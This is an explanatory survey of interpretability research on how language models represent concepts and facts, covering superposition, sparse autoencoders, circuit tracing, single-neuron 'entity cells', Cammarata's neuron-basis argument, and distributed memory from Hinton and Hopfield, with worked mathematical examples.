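A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A model that can write about most people and places in an encyclopedia needs many more concepts than that. But the directions don't have to be exactly at right angles, and the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

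The drawback is interference, since reading one concept also picks up a little of the others. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, positive or negative. If $k$ other concepts are present at full strength, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical error is $\sqrt{k/4096}$. Compared with a signal of 1, this error is small with 100 other concepts, at about 0.16, but as large as the signal with 4,096.

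Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. This is plausible in language, because nearly all words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King or the Eiffel Tower. Compressed sensing is a mathematical precedent, since it can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most of the numbers in the long list are zero.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

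Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would actually produce superposition. Their toy network compresses a list of concept strengths $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the concepts' directions, $b$ is a list of constants, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The three directions are then 120 degrees apart, and each pair has a dot product of −0.5. With $b$ set to zero, the network gives these readings for concepts A, B and C:

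| Concepts present | Reading before the ReLU | Reading after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one concept is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU sets the spurious negative readings for the other concepts to zero. When two are active together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

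Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often concepts coincide. Suppose each is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and always at full strength. The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when two concepts are present and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is

$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5 + p^3 \times 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

The network could instead give two concepts a dimension each and drop the third. Its best constant output for the missing concept is that concept's average, $p$, which gives an expected error of $p(1-p)$. The triangle has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one-third. The triangle's error is about 65 times smaller at $p = 0.01$ but more than twice as large at $p = 0.5$.

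A toy network trained to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions keeps only the two most important when all five are usually present. When each concept is absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stores four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

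The formula for the error explains the difference. When exactly one concept is present at full strength, the total error over all the possible cases is

$$\sum_i I_i\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of concept $i$. The first sum is the cost of representing a concept badly, and the second is the cost of interference. A negative dot product costs nothing in the second sum, and a slightly negative $b_j$ also removes small positive ones. The network can therefore discard low levels of noise, although it loses a little of the real signal as well.

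These networks learned from artificial data with rare, independent concepts built in. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results extend to real networks.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found what they believe was the first example of such sharing in real language models. They searched Pythia, a family of open models, for neurons that respond to two-word terms such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons seemed to fit almost perfectly, but on a much larger sample of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

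Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Each neuron also responded to different unrelated phrases, so only "social security" activated all three strongly. They found similar cases for all 21 terms they tried, in the early layers of a one-billion-parameter model. Phrases suit superposition particularly well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere with each other, as in the first row of the table.

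Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. In a layer of neurons, superposition implies polysemanticity because the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons and therefore no polysemantic ones.

Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common contexts, A to D, each have a different correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for both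 A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the mixed neuron. The team also trained models that allowed only one active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. Some researchers argue that the field has diagnosed superposition too readily.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

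In the toy network, the experimenters know the concepts in advance. In a language model they see only the activations $h$, and have to work out both the directions and how strongly each one is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to do both. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activations:

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

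The vector $e_i$ detects feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $c_i$ and $b$ are constants. The number of features $F$ is usually larger than the number of dimensions, and researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, a large dictionary could rebuild the activations in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The second term includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long.

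Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for, and it never uses the model's output. People or other models label the features afterwards, based on the text that activates them. Changing a feature therefore tests whether it has the effect expected from its label.

### Results in small language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, with 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They used the same vector to detect a feature and to rebuild it. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from sample text, and a language model then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

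On average, SAE features scored higher than single coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in the later layers and almost vanished in the last. The scores were also far from perfect. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

The causal tests are more convincing. One feature was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". In another test, the model read a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, and the team replaced some feature strengths with those from a version about Vanessa. Reproducing the model's predictions for Vanessa took fewer changes with features than with principal components, a standard way of splitting up data.

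Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on its neuron activations and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. One of those features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly.

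This feature's direction has sizeable components on at least 27 neurons, and even the neuron that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made Arabic text harder for the model to predict. When the team fixed the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced text matching the feature's label, even after a prompt counting from one to ten. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91.

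They had chosen the Arabic feature because it was easy to test, so they also rated a broader sample of 162 features and neurons. The rater was a member of the team but didn't know which were features and which were neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

To check whether the features reflected what the model had learned or only patterns in the text, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE. Most of the features it found were for single tokens, and the others made little sense. Replacing the real activations with the original SAE's reconstruction kept 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to prediction. The largest dictionary kept 94.5 per cent, although larger dictionaries also split broad features into narrower ones.

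### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, as the counting argument requires.

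One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones include references to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Many other features each respond to one concept in several languages. This is good evidence for concepts as units, because a particular wording can't explain a response to both text and images. A feature in the smallest dictionary responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

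The team also steered the model by fixing features at chosen values while it generated text. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. Changing features related to deception and bias changed its output in ways that fitted the features' labels. These tests show that the features can influence behaviour, but such extreme settings are weaker evidence of how the model normally uses them.

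The dictionaries are also incomplete, though they explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

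### A fact as a connection between concepts

An SAE describes only activations, but if a fact is a connection between concepts, it lies in the weights, such as those that turn the direction for the Eiffel Tower into the direction for Paris. Tracing such a connection is difficult because it may pass through feed-forward layers, where each neuron mixes many features.

A transcoder gets around this by standing in for the feed-forward layer. It has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output $\mathrm{FF}(h)$:

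$$\Bigl\|\mathrm{FF}(h) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\, d_i\Bigr\|^2 + \text{a penalty for using many features}$$

Each feature now has an input vector and an output vector, like the key and value of a neuron, but there can be many more features than neurons. Leaving out normalisation, the direct connection from one feature to another in a later layer is the dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ of the first feature's output vector and the second's input vector. This number depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

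Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version of the transcoder in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later layers. They drew an attribution graph for a given prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and its links show how much each node contributes to the next. The graph treats the movement of information by attention as fixed and has separate nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

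*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) presents these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses the state as an intermediate step, and the step from state to capital works for other states too.

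The model could still store separate facts, with one entry for "Dallas is in Texas" and another for "the capital of Texas is Austin", and look them up in turn. But the two steps would need a common way of representing Texas, and the swap suggests that the Texas features provide it. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to combine the two-step route with a simpler association. Each "concept" in the published graph is a group of related features that the researchers put together by hand, and the method gave satisfying explanations for only a minority of the prompts they tried.

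### Known and unknown names

Lindsey and colleagues also found features that track whether a name is familiar. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, features for being unable to answer are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default features, and the model answers that he plays basketball. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and the model replies that it doesn't know.

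When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess. The model had no fact about Batkin to recall, so these features must respond to something other than a stored answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that some made-up answers arise in the same way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the requested fact.

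## The view that single neurons carry concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, so a researcher who uses one studies an approximation of the model. The autoencoder would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons already represented concepts. Most of the field gave up on neurons because so many looked polysemantic, but several studies from 2026 argue that this was premature.

### Grandmother cells

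The idea that single neurons carry concepts comes from neuroscience. In 1967 Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain has "gnostic" neurons, each of which stands for one familiar thing. Jerome Lettvin introduced the term "grandmother cell" around 1969, in a course at MIT. He made up a story about a surgeon who cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing every cell that responds to her, and who then starts work on grandmother cells. For decades people used the term mainly as a joke, or in textbooks as an example of a view that was easy to criticize.

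In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from single neurons in patients with epilepsy. Some neurons each responded to a single famous person, including one that responded to both pictures of Halle Berry and her written name. The recordings couldn't show that no other neuron responded to Berry, or that this one would never respond to anybody else. The team therefore described the results as sparse coding, in which few neurons respond to each thing, and didn't claim to have found grandmother cells.

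Artificial networks are easier to study because researchers can record and change every neuron. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes a similar neuron in CLIP, a model that links images with text. It responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man, so it covers a small family of related things rather than one character.

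### Entity cells in a language model

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven language models for neurons that each stand for one entity, such as a person or a place. They used 200 well-known entities and prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". The prompts for each entity asked for different properties, whereas the search for knowledge neurons had varied the wording of a single fact. A neuron that responds to every prompt about an entity therefore probably tracks that entity.

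For each neuron they took the activation at the last token of the name. They subtracted the neuron's average over 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts, which gives a standardised activation $z$. The neuron's score for the entity is then

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

Suppose one neuron's values on two prompts are 8 and 10, and another's are 2 and 18. The second has the higher average, but the first scores 81 and the second only 12.5, because the score increases with consistency as well as strength. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

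In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the candidate was in the first six layers for 99 per cent of the entities. The method does not force this result, and in the other models most candidates were also in early layers. The pattern fits the causal tracing by Meng and colleagues, in which the lowest layers seemed to carry the subject's identity and the middle layers seemed to add its properties.

But some neuron always comes first in a ranking, even if the model has no cell for that entity. Yona and colleagues therefore tested whether recall depends on the candidates. They multiplied a candidate's activation by numbers down to −3 and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. On their scale, 1 is normal recall, and the baseline is recall when unfamiliar names replace the entity's name. When they changed the activation of the Obama cell, neuron 10,941 in layer 2, recall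 of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump fell only to 0.996.

Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this test, including 26 of the 48 people and 56 of the 82 places. But multiplying by −3 makes a neuron add the opposite of its usual output, three times as strongly, so some of the damage may come from this new signal rather than from the loss of the usual one.

The reverse experiment tested whether activating one cell is enough for the model to answer questions about an entity. The team replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the internal state at X to an average over entities. They then set the Obama cell to a value based on its activation for Obama. The test covered the 109 questions for which the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens when it was given the real name. With the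 correct cell active, the right answer was in the top five for 63.3 per cent of these questions, compared with 1.8 per cent with only the average state or with another entity's cell.

This is a striking effect for one neuron, but it is probably somewhat inflated. The team tried nine strengths, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and kept the best one for each entity. They also used only two prompts to locate each neuron, which can make the choice of neuron unstable.

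The same Obama cell ranked first for most misspellings of his name, and the Paris cell ranked first for the city's name in several languages. Yona and colleagues conclude that the cells identify entities rather than particular strings of letters. A few cells on their list fit this conclusion less well. Japan shares its cell with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method measures activation at that word. At least some of these cells may therefore respond to a word or a cluster of related things, much like CLIP's spider neuron.

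The evidence is also much stronger for Qwen2.5-7B than for other models. A version of it trained to follow instructions kept nearly the same cells, but changing the cells had weaker effects in Qwen3-8B and even less consistent effects in other model families.

Even entity cells with strong effects seem to identify a subject rather than store a fact about it. Activating the Obama cell helps the model answer different questions about him, which suggests that other parts of the network supply the answers. Yona and colleagues compare the cells to a vocabulary of entities that gives access to facts held elsewhere.

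### Circuits made of neurons

An entity cell is an extreme case, but neurons could also be useful units if a small number of them together explained what the model does. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAE features, partly because researchers measured the neurons' contribution at the output of the feed-forward layer, after its second matrix had already mixed the neurons' output vectors. That output uses the coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary.

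Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the neurons' activations instead. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each type of sentence they ranked the neurons by their contribution to this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences, and kept the top ones as a circuit. Then they set everything outside the circuit to its average value and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

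Let $m$ be the average margin by which the model scores the right verb above the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the margin in the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the margin when every component has its average value. If these are 4 and 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. The team also ran the opposite test, in which they set only the circuit to its average values. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same ratio should then fall to 0.

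Circuits of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than equally good circuits built from the layer's outputs. With integrated gradients, the ranking method Dai and colleagues had used, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when assigning credit. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The SAE features improved only slightly, so the gap in size closed.

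Neurons also have a practical advantage over SAE features in circuits. An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so a circuit of SAE features may need an extra component to account for the error. A circuit of neurons uses the model's own parts and needs no extra training.

Choosing between "have" and "has" is a narrow task, and a small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has one meaning. In a second experiment, which comes closer to recall, Arora and colleagues repeated the test in which a model names the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had needed a specially trained replacement for the feed-forward layers to trace the same steps in Claude. Still, each step in Arora and colleagues' experiment corresponds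 to a set of neurons, so the result doesn't support one neuron per concept.

### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in Google's 2014 image-recognition model InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped make the example famous in 2020, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. He set out his new view on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

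He argues that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. These cases make the explanation harder to dismiss as hindsight, since almost any two images have something in common if one looks long enough. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

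Cammarata also withdraws an example of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to feed into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does. If none does, the network would gain nothing from storing "car" that way. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure such an example needs.

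He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition, in which a neuron first responds to one thing during training, then to related cases, and then to cases related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes another case from the essay. A neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

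The two explanations have different consequences for memory. If a network puts unrelated concepts on the same neuron because they rarely occur together, researchers can learn almost nothing from which concepts share a neuron. If it extends neurons to related cases, the grouping reflects what the network has learned.

### What happens when a network has less room

The two explanations also lead to different predictions for smaller networks. If networks rely on superposition, one with fewer neurons should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron, whereas under Cammarata's hypothesis it should draw fewer distinctions.

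To find out, he first had to deal with the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, adding later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. By his assessment, between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. When he retrained the original architecture, the deep layers were still hard to interpret, but even the least interpretable neurons he followed seemed to spread into related subjects.

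Cammarata then trained versions of the improved model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. The smaller networks had coarser concepts, but he saw no sign that they mixed unrelated ones.

This seems to conflict with the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which stored five rare concepts as a pentagon in two dimensions, but the results could both be correct if the outcome depends on how much the concepts have in common. The toy network's concepts were independent, so it had no related ones to merge. Real images contain many kinds of car that look alike, and a network that runs short of neurons loses little by treating them all as cars.

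Cammarata's evidence concerns whether single neurons have more than one meaning. Even if every neuron in a language model had only one, the residual stream would still need superposition, because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Most of the experiments described here come from image models, in which a person can quickly see whether the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron have something in common.

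### A first audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, the main evidence in the essay is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in most current models have a gate. Instead of one input vector they have two, $g$ and $u$, and their activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The SiLU function turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor, the gate, determines whether the neuron contributes. If the gate is open, the neuron adds its output vector to the stream when the second factor is positive and subtracts it when the second factor is negative. These two cases can have different meanings, and the audit counts them separately, as "poles".

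Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent aren't yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be to ignore it. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some activations also seemed unrelated because the auditing tool looked only at the preceding text. For the Titanic neuron, these often came just before the word "boat".

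These results differ greatly from earlier work, but the studies used different standards. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. He has since returned to that model, which gives the closest thing to a direct comparison. He now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Since the model is the same, the change must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers the standard too loose, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports.

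### Strong activations and modes

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published a follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They measured what a neuron does instead of asking whether its triggers look alike. Cammarata co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent check of his essay. The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of its many small feed-forward networks.

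First they measured how much the weak activations matter. Each time the model processed text, they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in these networks, and the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2, this would increase the perplexity by about 6 per cent. However, an average over ordinary text could hide greater damage to rarely used abilities.

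If weak activations hardly affect the output, many of the odd inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic may have little effect on it either. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range, and that descriptions of the neurons are also most precise there.

Next they sorted each neuron's strong activations by function. They traced which earlier neurons caused individual activations and which later neurons used them, then grouped activations with similar connections into what they call modes. Pieces of text that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network handles them the same way. A neuron can also have a separate mode for a minor role. For example, a Colorado neuron has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

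Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were polysemantic, but even these had few modes. The analysis also includes random directions as baselines. This comparison matters because a clustering method can find a few tidy groups in almost any data. If arbitrary mixtures of neurons had equally few modes, the result would reflect the method and give no reason to prefer neurons as units.

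The last part of the study tested written descriptions. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and summarised its behaviour in plain language, and the team checked the summaries in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict from the description whether the neuron will respond to a passage | 95 per cent accuracy against random text |
| Predict its strong activations token by token and use them in place of the real ones | Recovers 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron |
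| Write new text that should activate the neuron | Stronger activations than anywhere in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The first test is fairly easy to pass. A random passage rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in the western United States" might be enough. The second is more demanding because it checks whether the description captures enough detail for the model to keep working. The third guards against descriptions that only summarise known examples. All three are more useful here than the percentages in the audit because they don't require anyone to decide whether the neuron's triggers are really one concept.

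### What a neuron writes

Different inputs can activate a neuron, but it always adds the same vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpret neurons mainly by this vector.

The main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". Its triggers alone make it look polysemantic, because software and scripture have little in common. An automatic description of those triggers didn't mention the name.

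A neuron has only one output vector, so it is bound to look more uniform when judged by its output. That vector could still combine two unrelated concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found that this happened about 1 per cent of the time or less in the cases they sampled. Their figure doesn't show whether a neuron stands for a particular individual. The John neuron, for example, writes a name that belongs to many people, so the model needs other neurons to tell one John from another.

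They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Neurons in early and late layers can therefore be compared directly, without a separate dictionary of what directions mean in each layer.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model about as well as trained methods did. These results suggest the meanings assigned to the neurons are accurate enough to be useful, even if they are incomplete.

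Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so one neuron rarely held the fact alone. The neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. For the Eiffel Tower's location, they might include neurons for France, landmarks and the word "Paris", each adding some support for the answer.

This seems to conflict with the results on entity cells, where changing one neuron was enough to disrupt recall. The difference may be partly due to the models, since Yona and colleagues found their strongest effects in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker ones in the other models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neurons may also have different functions. If an early neuron helps to identify the subject, all the later routes to an answer could depend on it, even if recalling the answer then involves many neurons. In that case no neuron would be used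 for only one fact, and removing a fact would require changing neurons that are also used for others.

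## The view that knowledge is spread over the whole network

If a network uses the same neurons for many facts, it may not keep any one of them in a particular place. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues argued that every connection in a distributed memory helps to store many patterns, so no pattern has a location of its own. They saw this sharing as a strength because it lets a network represent things precisely with few units and apply what it learns about one thing to similar things.

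### Coarse coding

Suppose a network has to represent the position of a dot on a plane, using units that are either on or off. It could divide the plane into small zones and give each zone its own unit, or it could use large, overlapping zones so that every dot activates many units. Hinton and colleagues call the second method coarse coding. The active units together locate the dot more precisely than a single small-zone unit would, even though each one covers a larger area.

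To see why, imagine the dot moving along a straight line. The set of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and with larger zones it crosses more edges. For $n$ zones of radius $r$ in a space with $k$ dimensions, the accuracy $a$ grows as

$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. With one unit per zone, accuracy grows only with the $k$th root of $n$, so a tenfold improvement in six dimensions would take a million times as many units.

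Coarse coding fails when many dots are close together, because different arrangements then activate the same units. It also gives neighbouring positions similar effects on the rest of the network. This is usually desirable for positions, but it seems wrong for arbitrary associations. For instance, "cat" and "cot" look alike but have unrelated meanings.

Hinton and colleagues showed that shared units can handle such cases too. In their scheme, each unit in a middle layer responds to a whole set of words and supports every feature of meaning that any of those words has. A feature becomes active only if all the active middle units support it. The chance that a wrong feature slips through is

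$$f = \bigl[1-(1-p)^{w-1}\bigr]^{u}$$

where $p$ is the share of words that have the feature, $w$ is the number of words per unit, and $u$ is the number of middle units that each word activates. If 1 per cent of words have the feature and each unit serves 40 words, one unit wrongly supports it about a third of the time. Ten units all do so about once in 77,000 cases. This network would need only a quarter as many middle units as there are words. If 20 per cent of words had the feature, however, it would almost always slip through, so the scheme depends on features being rare, as superposition does.

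### Damage, relearning and generalisation

Hinton and colleagues trained a small network of this kind on 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings. It had 20 middle units, and it eventually gave the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing one middle unit usually made errors slightly more common for several words, but didn't erase any word. In 10,000 tests with a missing unit, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

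They then added noise to all the connections of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. The network relearned much faster than it had first learned. Errors also fell substantially on a few words left out of the retraining, although they were unrelated to the practised words, because retraining removed noise from weights that all the words shared. If each word had its own unit, the omitted words would have stayed damaged, so Hinton and colleagues regard this recovery as a signature of distributed storage. The test is useful because it doesn't require finding the memory first.

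Sharing also produces generalisation. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the same change in the weights affects the similar pattern for gorillas, so the network will tend to expect gorillas to like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, further changes weaken the link between liking onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, but leave the link to the part specific to chimpanzees. In the ROME example, the same kind of overlap shifted the model's location for the Louvre towards Madrid. Whether this counts as generalisation or interference depends on whether the similar items should change together.

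### Two memories in one set of weights

The physicist John Hopfield described a network in 1982 that makes the sharing easy to follow by hand. Every unit has the value +1 or −1 and has a connection to every other unit. To store a pattern, one adds 1 to the weight between two units if their values match in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if they differ. For several patterns $x^1, x^2, \dots$ the weights are

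$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\mu} x_i^{\mu} x_j^{\mu} \qquad (i \neq j)$$

To recall a pattern, each unit multiplies the other units' values by the connecting weights, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total as its new value. The units keep updating until their values stop changing.

Take six units and two patterns, A = (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1) and B = (+1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1). The weights are then:

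| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **3** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **4** | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **6** | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both patterns contribute equally to every nonzero weight. If the network starts in pattern A with unit 2 wrongly set to −1, the unit's input from units 3, 5 and 6 is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so it switches to +1 and the network has recovered A. If the network starts in pattern B with unit 2 wrongly set to +1, the same three weights give an input of −6, and the unit switches to −1. The weights for unit 2 therefore determine its correct value only in combination with the rest of the pattern.

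A third pattern, (−1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1), exceeds this small network's capacity. Once its contributions are added to the weights, unit 1 receives an input of −1 in pattern A, where the unit should be +1, so pattern A is no longer stable.

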